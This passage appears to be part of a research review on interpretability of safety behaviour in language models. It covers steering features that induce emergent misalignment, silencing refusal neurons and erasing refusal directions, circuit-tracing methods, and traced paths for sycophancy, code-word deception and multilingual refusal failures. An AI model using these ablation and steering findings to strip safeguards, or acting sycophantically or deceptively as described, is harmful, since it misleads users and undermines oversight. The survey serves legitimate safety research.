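They repeated the method on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, a behaviour close to sycophancy. The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to heated political argument, and they named it "provocative". In models without these problems, adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested. Two behaviours that look unrelated can therefore share a feature that can produce both. The formula is an approximation, though, and becomes unreliable when the gradient changes a lot between a feature's current level and its average.

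### Steering in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's search in four open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice about the same subject, then compared the two. In the copies trained on harmful advice, features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and unrestricted characters had become more active, while features linked to refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant had become less active.

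The researchers chose 126 candidate features by reading their descriptions, and 25 of them caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The table compares the strongest feature in each model with training on bad advice. For steering, it gives the highest misalignment rate reached while at least 90% of answers remained coherent.

| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers from steering | Misaligned answers from training |
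|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 25% |

Some training on security advice gave Llama and Qwen rates of about 27%, but with many more incoherent answers. Other researchers, using a different selection method, had already found three of the four Llama features that worked, so the result is fairly robust.

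As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features from the same lists of most-changed features. A random feature's best rate averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2 to 5% for the chosen features. They report this control for three models, but not for the one that reached 62%. How much a feature's activity had risen didn't predict how well it steered, which supports OpenAI's move to a different ranking.

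A feature's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict its ability to remove it. The strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently correct misaligned copies across the three subjects, while a different Gemma 2 feature, linked to megalomaniacal declarations, brought the rate of misaligned answers close to 1%. Strengthening features that training had weakened worked too. In Llama, strengthening one linked to the assistant role cut misaligned answers after medical training from 23% to under 2%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every misaligned answer depends on a single "evil" feature.

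### Why steering doesn't show the usual route

Steering with a feature shows that the later layers can turn it into misaligned behaviour, but not that the behaviour normally comes from that feature, since steering can push the feature's activity far beyond the level that training produces.

Suppose bad training raises three features by 2 units each, and the model misbehaves whenever their total exceeds 5. In the original model, raising any one of them by 6 causes misbehaviour. In the retrained model, removing any one of them lowers the total from 6 to 4 and stops the misbehaviour. Steering any one feature would therefore work in both directions, even though each supplies only a third of the signal.

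Nadaf compared what can produce misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with what usually does. He had the model read the same answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful. For each of four subjects, he used the differences in activations to extract four directions for the reckless persona. The four sets overlapped far more than random ones would, so the model already had a representation of the persona that was partly shared across subjects before any bad training. He then added or removed these directions at different times.

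| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad training, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Persona added to the original model, strongest usable dose | 45.4% |
| Persona removed throughout bad training | 0% |
| Random directions removed throughout bad training | 27.5% |

When Nadaf removed the persona directions only after the harmful training, misalignment fell by 36%, with an error range of 17% to 52%. These directions can produce more misalignment than the training did, but they seem to account for only about a third of the misalignment caused by training once it has formed. The rest may depend on other pathways, or removing directions at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

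The complete prevention is less impressive because the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on. By contrast, when Orgad and colleagues deleted weights before narrow training, the models still learned the bad advice but generalised it less. Another weakness is that Nadaf's random control matched the number of directions removed but not how much of the model's activity they carried.

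A low-dimensional change in activations can come from weight changes that lie almost entirely in other directions. Blocking weight updates along the persona directions during training had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% in that experiment's own control. In models that other researchers had already misaligned, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total change in weights.

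### What alignment training adds to a base model

The same design can compare a base model, which has only had pretraining, with its aligned version. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) did this for eight such pairs from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Its method, contrastive neuron attribution, averages each MLP neuron's activation over harmful prompts and separately over harmless ones. After discarding neurons that are highly active on almost any prompt, it selects the 0.1% with the largest difference between the two averages.

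Silencing these neurons in the aligned models cut refusals by 36 to 98%, and by more than half in six of the eight models. The study identified refusals by keyword search, so part of the drop may be a change in wording, as it was for the neurons that Liu and colleagues removed. StrongREJECT scores for harmful content rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models.

In the base models, the method also found neurons in late layers that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, but changing them mostly altered the topic or wording of the text. Herring and colleagues conclude that alignment training turns an existing structure into a refusal gate. The comparison is not entirely fair, because most base models hardly ever refuse, so their refusal rates were already low. But the rate for Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that refused most, fell from 35% to 21% when the researchers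 silenced its neurons.

The researchers looked more closely at the 200 neurons with the largest differences in the smallest Llama model and a small Qwen model. They did the same for two harmless tasks, naming capital cities and matching verbs to their subjects.

| Measurement | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal neurons in the last three layers, base model | 82% | 72.5% |
| Refusal neurons in the last three layers, aligned model | 87% | 58% |
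| Capital-city neurons in the last three layers, aligned model | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| Grammar neurons in the last three layers, aligned model | 82.5% | 57.5% |
| Refusal neurons shared by the base and aligned models | 8.5% | 14% |

Few of the neurons are the same before and after alignment, so the structure that exists beforehand is mostly a matter of which layers they occupy. The late position isn't specific to refusal, because the neurons for capitals and grammar are just as late. This may partly reflect the method, which compares raw activations across layers and would favour late neurons if activations generally grow with depth. The gate's neurons seem to come largely from alignment training, as does the refusal direction in OLMo-3.

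### Training that spreads safeguards across neurons

If training creates a sparse safeguard, different training might create a less sparse one. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried this with four models that already refused harmful requests. They identified the neurons most important to refusal and gradually switched them off, in order of importance, while training each model on 1,000 examples of preferred and rejected answers. The rest of the network had to learn to refuse without those neurons. After training, they switched the neurons back on.

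They then ran a new search for safety neurons in each retrained model and removed the ones they found. In a separate test, they erased the refusal direction. The table gives StrongREJECT harmfulness scores.

| Model | Neurons removed, original | Neurons removed, retrained | Direction erased, original | Direction erased, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
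| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

Even after three times as many rounds of removal, the retrained models scored no more than 0.39. They refused harmless requests about as rarely as before, and most measures of general ability changed by less than four percentage points.

Controls on the Gemma model show that extra training alone doesn't explain the result. The score after neuron removal was 0.23 with the full method, 0.52 with the same preference training but no neurons switched off, and 0.50 with random neurons switched off. Switching off all the safety neurons at the start gave 0.38, so the gradual schedule also helped.

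This is good evidence that refusal depends on a few neurons partly because of how developers train a model. It is weaker evidence that the new safeguard is spread widely, because Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not measure how many neurons carry it. The new safety neurons might just be harder to find with current methods. The retrained models also resisted ten kinds of reworded or persuasive prompts much better. Such prompts leave the neurons intact, so refusal may have become stronger as well as more distributed. For harmful generation, the closest evidence that sparsity depends on training is still the comparison of OLMo-3's training stages.

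## How a signal is traced from layer to layer

A list of the parts that matter for a behaviour doesn't show how they are connected, so some studies also trace a signal from layer to layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) learns a harm direction for each layer of a model and measures how closely the running vector at the last token aligns with it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful prompts score near zero in roughly the first eight layers, rise steadily through the middle layers and reach about 0.4 or more in the late ones. Scores for harmless prompts don't rise in this way.

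This curve could come from a chain of layers that each strengthen the signal from the one before, or from layers that each read the same early signal and add a little harm of their own. Telling them apart requires evidence about the links between parts, and researchers accept very different kinds of evidence for a link.

### Links from correlation and similarity

The weakest evidence is that two parts tend to be active together. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, used it to study refusal in ten languages. They first identified safety neurons, then looked for pairs in adjacent layers that were active together on harmful requests. The share of requests that activate both neurons is not enough, since two neurons that are each active on 90% of requests will both be active on 81% by chance. The researchers therefore also used the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no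 data:

φ = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

p_A and p_B are the shares of requests that activate neurons A and B, and p_AB is the share that activates both. In this invented example, the two neurons are linked more strongly on harmful requests.

| Requests | A active | B active | Both active | Expected by chance | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50% | 50% | 40% | 25% | 0.60 |
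| Harmless | 20% | 20% | 8% | 4% | 0.25 |

Miao and colleagues kept a link between neurons A and B if the two were often active together, φ was high and statistically significant, and φ was sufficiently higher on harmful requests than on harmless ones. But an earlier neuron could still be driving both A and B, so they also looked for causal links. They set one neuron to its average level on harmless requests and measured how much each safety neuron in the next layer changed. Their final map combines both kinds of link, so some connections may rest on correlation alone.

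Setting the neurons on the map to their average activations on harmless prompts weakened refusal much more than doing the same to a random set of equal size. This shows that the neurons matter, but it doesn't test the connections between them, because the intervention changes the neurons themselves. The map also leaves out any neuron's direct effect on a distant layer.

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) correlates sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 24,576 features in each, which gives over 6 billion possible links between adjacent layers. Some of the strongest links came from features that merely persist. A feature for panic appeared in each of layers 0 to 5, with correlations of 0.96 or more from one layer to the next. This is probably the same information staying in the residual stream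 rather than a six-step pathway. Other links suggested real computation, such as a feature for Estonia that was almost never active unless two earlier features for Baltic places were. When the researchers ablated features, they found that correlation was only weakly related to causal effect.

Feature flow graphs can be built without any text. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) take a feature's direction and find the most similar direction at three earlier points: the residual stream entering the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. A close match only in the residual stream suggests that the feature already existed, while a close match only in the MLP output suggests that the MLP created it. Repeating the search backwards through the layers produces the graph. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the best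 match switched off the later feature more often than removing a random choice from the five best, so similarity is some evidence of a causal link.

Matching by similarity can trace a feature that persists across layers, but not one that triggers something different. For example, a flow graph would probably miss the link that Kompella and Mahajan found between the harm direction and the late change towards refusal, because the two are nearly at right angles. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains features to match across layers, so its high match scores are partly a result of the training objective.

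### Path patching

Path patching tests the link between two parts of a network by changing what one sends to the other while holding other routes fixed. Suppose attention heads A, B and C sit in successive layers. B reads from A, C reads from both, and C's output is the score for a user's wrong answer. A's activation is 1 when the user gives no opinion and 3 when they state one. B doubles A's value and C adds its two inputs, so stating an opinion raises C's output from 1 + 2 = 3 to 3 + 6 = 9.

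Ordinary activation patching sets A back to its old value of 1 and lets everything after it change. C falls by 6, but this doesn't show how much of the effect went through B. To isolate the direct route, a researcher sends C the old value of A and keeps B at 6. To isolate the indirect route, the researcher calculates what B would be if A were 1 and sends C only that change in B. The last column shows the results when C takes the larger of its inputs instead of adding them.

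| Route patched | C receives from A | C receives from B | C, if it adds | C, if it takes the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| A to C | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| A to B to C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If C adds its inputs, the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is 4, for a total of 6. If C takes the larger input, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 3, but the total is 4. The remaining 1 appears only when both routes change together, so the effects of separate paths don't always sum to the total effect.

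*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the smallest GPT-2 works out who receives something in a sentence, introduced the procedure:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with A's activation from the other prompt. Hold the other heads at their original values, and record what C would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more with C set to the recorded value, and measure the change in the output.

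Holding B fixed in step 2 blocks the route through B. But the procedure recomputes the MLPs, so a route from A through an MLP to C still counts as direct.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single links to whole sets of paths. A network with two layers has four routes from input to output: through neither layer, through either one alone, or through both. They give each route its own copy of the input, then feed a different prompt into every route that a hypothesis treats as unimportant. The score is

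proportion explained = 1 − (change with unimportant routes altered) / (change with all tested routes altered)

One test used induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, a model can predict "athan" by copying what followed the earlier "N". In the simplest account, an early head labels each token with the one before it, and a later head uses the label to find what to copy. In a two-layer model, the paths in this account contributed to the effect of the later heads but explained only 28% of it. Adding more paths raised the figure to 73.5%, partly by accounting for one head that also repeated earlier words regardless of what came before them.

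A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient on the prompts tested, but other paths may contribute too. For example, if five identical parts all contribute to an output and any three are enough to produce it, the method would favour a set of three.

### Sparse feature circuits

Testing every link separately soon becomes impractical. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers of 25 heads, which makes 705,000 pairs of heads in different layers, and there are far more pairs of features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the same kind of gradient estimate as Orgad and colleagues. It multiplies the change in a feature's activation between two prompts by the gradient of the output score. It estimates the links between features in a similar way, discards features and links with small effects, and averages over many prompts. The estimate was too low in the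 earliest layers, so the researchers improved it by using gradients at ten points between the two activations.

The method was tested on grammar in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to choose "does" rather than "do" to agree with "athlete". Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, but it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

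Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours features, because whatever a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct goes into an error node, which counts as one node even though it can contain many signals. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream badly disrupted the model. A circuit small enough for the researchers to label by hand had 86 nodes. It contained two readable pathways, one of which carried whether the subject was singular or plural past the intervening clause, but the whole circuit explained only 21% of the model's performance.

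### How attribution graphs are built

Attribution graphs give exact links, but in a simplified copy of the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). To build the copy, they replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers then add back the transcoder's errors on the prompt under study, so the copy gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

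They also freeze the attention patterns, which specify how much each head draws from each position, and the normalisation, which rescales the running vector before a part reads it. Freezing means keeping these at the values they had in the original run. If they could change, the effect of one feature on another would depend on all the other features, and the links would no longer add up. With them frozen, the link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

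link(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and the effective weight w is how much each unit of that activation adds to t's input. The weight covers every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Routes through other features appear as separate links.

In an invented example, s has an activation of 4 and contributes 0.3 per unit of activation to t through the residual stream. An attention head would carry another 0.4 per unit if it gave s's position all its attention, but it gives half, so it adds 0.2. The effective weight is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the link from s to t is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. The total input to t is the sum of this link and three others.

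| Source | Activation | Effective weight | Link to t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature s | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature u | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A word in the prompt | | | 0.7 |
| Error node | | | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

The error node stands for the true MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction of it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for a model that also takes images as input. Error nodes have no incoming links, so a trace that reaches one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues met this problem when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

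The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model makes up an answer because of this suppression, the standard graph won't show the feature that would otherwise have prevented it.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To choose which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the links and rescale those entering each node so that they sum to 1. They then add up each node's influence on the output over all routes. If P supplies half of Q's input and Q supplies 40% of the output's input, P's influence through Q is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. If P also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 30%. With the rescaled links in a matrix M, the calculation for every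 pair of nodes is

influence = M + M² + M³ + …

where M covers direct links, M² covers routes of two links, and so on. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the links that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500.

The table shows the effect of different thresholds on one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or discarded nodes.

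| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The number of nodes in a published graph therefore depends partly on the threshold, and its apparent shape may too. The number of steps also depends on the transcoder. On a prompt about capital cities, using a separate transcoder for each layer gave a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, while a cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the graph doesn't show it.

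### Whether the links hold in the original model

The links describe a copy of the model, so researchers check them by changing features in the original. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's calculated influence on another feature and the effect of ablating it. This is good support for using the graphs to suggest which features affect each other.

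Longer chains are less certain. When the researchers made the same change in the copy and the original, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. Some tests are also almost guaranteed to confirm a link. If a graph contains a link from A to B, suppressing A with attention frozen will almost always reduce B's input, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the link. It is more informative to test whether suppressing A also changes the features after B and the model's output.

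### Cost and coverage

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need and how many prompts their results describe.

| Method | Prompts covered | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation links (Miao and colleagues) | About 1,800 examples per language | Recording activations, plus interventions on each source neuron for causal links |
| Feature correlations (Balcells and colleagues) | 10 million tokens of general text | Comparing over 6 billion pairs of features |
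| Feature flow graphs (Laptev and colleagues) | No prompts needed | Comparing the directions of existing features |
| Path patching (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | A chosen set of prompt pairs | New runs for every hypothesis |
| Sparse feature circuits (Marks and colleagues) | One prompt or an average over many | Two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair for the simplest estimate |
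| Attribution graphs (Ameisen and colleagues) | One prompt and usually one output token | One backward pass for each target feature |

Attribution graphs also need transcoders, which take a lot of computation to train. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Compression reduced the storage needed for the saved activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model would take about 3,800 processor-hours.

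Once transcoders have been trained, tracing a prompt takes much less computation. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software that traces prompts in models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have also replicated and extended the method.

Extending a graph beyond one prompt is harder. Researchers can calculate a fixed weight between two features without any prompt, but many large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues could filter these out with data on which features are active together, but this brings back some reliance on correlation and can miss a feature that keeps another inactive.

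### How attention patterns are formed

The most serious omission in attribution graphs is why an attention head attends to one position rather than another. A head compares a query from the current position with keys from that position and earlier ones, then copies information from the positions that match best. Because attribution graphs freeze the attention pattern, they include the result of this comparison but don't show what produced it.

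Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem using a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, "B", to features active on option B, but it didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. In further experiments, they found features that mark the correct option, which they suspect guide attention. Similarly, a graph of a sycophantic answer might show information moving from the user's opinion to the answer without showing why the heads attended to the opinion.

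Path patching can investigate how attention patterns form, because a researcher can send a changed activation to only a head's queries or only its keys. The problem is largely unsolved for feature graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026), for example, traces features in an image generator but treats attention patterns as fixed.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes it easier to find which heads carry a link by retraining GPT-2 so that most attention connections have no effect. Explaining 90% of the links' strength then takes about a sixteenth as many query–key pairs, and each graph takes minutes instead of hours to calculate. The retraining does not make it easier to find out why a signal takes a particular route. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) addresses that question by identifying what queries and keys match on,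 without training an auxiliary model.

A full account would be much larger than the current graphs, because the match depends on pairs of features, one at each position. If 200 features are active at each of two positions, there are 40,000 possible pairs for a single head.

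## Traced paths for sycophancy, lying, deception and refusal

Researchers have traced paths for only a few behaviours, and most of that work is on refusal rather than harmful behaviours. The most detailed study of a harmful behaviour is Pandey's work on sycophancy, which covers twelve open-weight models from five developers.

### Heads that respond to false claims

Pandey asked whether a model uses the same attention heads when it gives in to a user's mistake as when it judges a false statement on its own. In the sycophancy prompts, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" Pandey calls the other task factual lying, although the model only has to say whether a statement is true or false.

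For each task, a head's importance is

importance = |mean output on wrong claims − mean output on right claims|

where the bars mean the length of the vector. The study then compares the top K heads for the two tasks, where K is the square root of the number of heads, rounded up. With this choice, two random lists would share about one head. The two tasks used different trivia questions.

| Model | Heads | Top heads compared | On both lists | Share |
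|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% |

Across the twelve models, the share ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. Heads that are active in every task explain only part of the overlap. The overlap was 4 to 7 times chance for unrelated tasks about sentiment or topic, compared with 12 to 25 times chance for tasks that involve correctness.

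However, both tasks contrast a wrong claim with a right one, so the ranking picks out heads that respond to wrong claims. It doesn't compare cases in which the model gave in with cases in which it objected. When Pandey told seven models to lie outright, the overlap with the sycophancy heads was lower in most of them, at 25% to 74%.

Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help this model resist agreeing with the user. But in Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points.

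The stable accuracy supports Pandey's view that the heads affect deference rather than knowledge. It also means that Gemma can judge a statement without them, even though they carry a signal about whether the statement is wrong. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed at 50%, which is no better than guessing, so it is weak evidence about what the heads do.

The path also seems to begin before these heads. In Gemma, the top heads attend to the same punctuation and template words whether the user is right or wrong. Pandey infers that those positions already contain information about the error, so earlier parts of the model must have put it there.

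### The 275 links in Gemma-2-2B

Pandey used path patching to measure 275 links in Gemma-2-2B, each either between two heads or from a head straight to the output. The links' strengths in the sycophancy task and the true-or-false task correlated at 0.993. For the 216 links that could also be compared under instructed lying, the correlations were at least 0.973. The figures were similar in Phi-4, a model from a different developer.

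This is good evidence that the tasks use many of the same links, but a few very strong links can produce a correlation this high even if the rest have little in common. Gemma's links do vary widely in strength. In the true-or-false task, links from shared heads restored, on average, 355 times as much of the effect as links from elsewhere. The correlation also doesn't show whether the heads form a chain or a tree, or act side by side.

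Behaviours can also share heads without sharing a signal. When users asked for agreement on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads ranked highly. But the direction for opinions was nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors, and silencing the heads had small effects that differed in sign between models.

To test whether the shared attention heads were sufficient for sycophancy, Pandey switched off every head and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads was enough to return sycophancy to its usual rate of 32%. In Phi-4, restoring one head produced a rate of 41%, compared with 1% in the intact model, so it didn't reproduce the model's normal behaviour. Mistral-7B never agreed with the user, no matter how many of the shared heads were restored.

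### Why removal stops working at 70 billion parameters

In Llama-3.1-70B, setting the 57 shared heads to their average output raised sycophancy by only 3.5 percentage points, with an error range of −10 to +17. Removing random heads had about the same effect. The result was similar in Llama-3.3-70B, a later version with the same base weights and updated training.

Pandey attributes this to greater redundancy in larger models. Two other interventions still had an effect. Copying in the heads' activations from prompts with a correct opinion closed about 13% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. Erasing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one.

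This support is fairly weak. The second intervention removes a direction whichever part wrote it, so it isn't a test of these heads, and closing 13% of a gap is a modest kind of sufficiency. A more direct test of redundancy would check whether other heads become more active after the removal. Several other explanations are possible:

- The test removes a smaller share of a larger model. The 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B are 6% of its heads, while the 57 in Llama-3.1-70B are 1.1%.
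- The ranking may select the wrong heads. It measures how much a head's output changes, not what that change does. Pandey checked it by patching single heads in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking heads by patching left only 3 of the top 15 in common between the tasks.
- MLPs may carry much of the effect. In Qwen2.5-72B, removing certain late MLPs changed the balance between agreeing and disagreeing a great deal, but barely changed what the shared heads wrote along the sycophancy direction.
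- Some of the heads may work against others. On a second measure, removing the shared heads in Llama-3.3-70B had an effect of −20%, where necessity predicts a positive number. Random heads gave −3%. Perfect backups should leave the result near zero, not reverse it.

Pandey also points to Llama-3.3-70B's low starting sycophancy rate of 3.5%, which leaves little room for change. That can't explain why sycophancy didn't rise, since erasing the direction raised it by 27 points from the same starting rate.

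The two 70-billion-parameter models also show that training can change the behaviour without replacing the heads. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5% between the two versions, yet the two tasks still shared 51 of their top 72 heads, compared with 57 before. Similarly, the toxic neurons in GPT-2 hardly changed when training made the model less toxic.

### Attribution graphs for keeping a secret

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) made attribution graphs for Qwen3-4B. In each of their 100 prompts, the instructions gave the model a code word to keep hidden, and a user then asked for it. They counted the model as deceptive if it didn't reveal the word. This is a narrow kind of deception, closer to keeping a secret on request than to misleading someone, and the prompts all follow similar templates.

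Lim and colleagues started from words such as "hidden" in each graph and followed the links towards the output, noting features with labels about secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a feature if changing its activity flipped the model's answer, which left 112 features. The ten most common each appeared in 55% to 95% of the prompts.

They suppressed a feature by changing its activation from x to −4x, and amplified it by changing the activation to 6x. Suppressing the top ten features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously withheld it. Amplifying them made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in 50% of the cases where it had withheld it. Amplifying features that only represented concealment shouldn't make the model reveal the word, so changes this large may partly disrupt the model.

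The controls were 100 groups of ten features drawn from the rest of the same list. The top ten had a significantly larger effect than these controls, but the researchers had already selected all the features on the list for flipping answers. A comparison with ordinary active features would be a better test of whether deception depends on the top ten.

The control groups also had a built-in disadvantage. The size of each change depends on the feature's activation, so a feature that is inactive on a prompt stays at zero. Common features are active more often, so they are changed more often, which could account for some of their larger effect.

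Lim and colleagues mapped the connections among the top ten features, keeping links that appeared in at least 30% of the prompts. They found that two features, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", were the sources of far more links than the rest. Each accounted for 60% of the inputs in the graph, compared with an average of 16% for the others. Suppressing these two together removed all the deceptive answers, while suppressing pairs of the other eight features removed 45.8% on average across the 28 possible pairs.

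The pair does seem to matter more than the others, but the reported significance looks too strong. A pair would come first among 29 by chance about 3% of the time, while the reported figure is below 0.1%. The map resembles a hub, with two features feeding many others. Steering tests the features but not the links between them, and all the results come from one model, one set of transcoders and one steering strength.

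### Many kinds of harm feeding one feature

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives the clearest example of a tree-like pattern. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed, and it refused. In the graph, features for the danger of this mixture feed more general "harmful requests" features, which then feed features for declining.

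The researchers also averaged link strengths over many contexts, rather than looking only at this prompt, and found that features for many specific kinds of harm fed into the general feature for harmful requests from a user. They suggest that the model learns the specific features in pretraining and that later training combines them into the general one.

Work on other models supports parts of this account. Yeo and colleagues found a similar link from harm features to refusal features. In OLMo-3, the moral directions came from pretraining, but most of the refusal direction came from later training.

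The graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku came to decline the request, so the pattern concerns the safeguard. It does not show which parts of the model would have written the advertisement. The case was also selected, and the researchers grouped related features by hand. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A model that recognises harm doesn't always refuse openly. A later Anthropic post by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, describes a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly, but picks a wrong option when a preceding statement suggests that the user will do something harmful with the answer. Here, a signal that normally supports a safeguard may also help produce a false answer.

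### Refusal pathways across languages

Miao and colleagues mapped refusal on a larger scale, using neurons instead of features. They wanted to know why models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages such as Swahili or Bengali than in English. For each language, they built a pathway by linking safety neurons based on co-activation and causal effect.

Most links in the Gemma-2-9B map rest on the weaker kind of evidence, since only 108 of its 3,971 entries passed the intervention test. In Qwen3-8B, 1,812 of 5,038 passed. The threshold for being active together is also low. A phi coefficient of 0.02 is enough, on a scale where 1 means a perfect association, provided the link meets the study's other conditions.

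Miao and colleagues tested the pathways by masking them, which means setting each neuron in them to its average activity on harmless prompts. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful answers to non-English requests. The last column shows the results when only the part of each pathway shared with the English one was masked.

| Model and set of requests | Unaltered | Random set masked | Whole pathway masked | Part shared with English masked |
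|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 31% | 34% | 60% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 44% | 41% | 61% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 33% | 33% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 44% | 45% | 77% | 79% |

The damage far exceeds that from masking a random set of equal size, and the neurons shared with English account for most of it.

In Qwen3-8B, masking the shared part did more damage than masking the whole pathway that contains it. This could not happen if every neuron on the pathway only added support for refusal. Some of the pathway's other neurons may weaken refusal, or masking the whole pathway may affect the model in a less predictable way.

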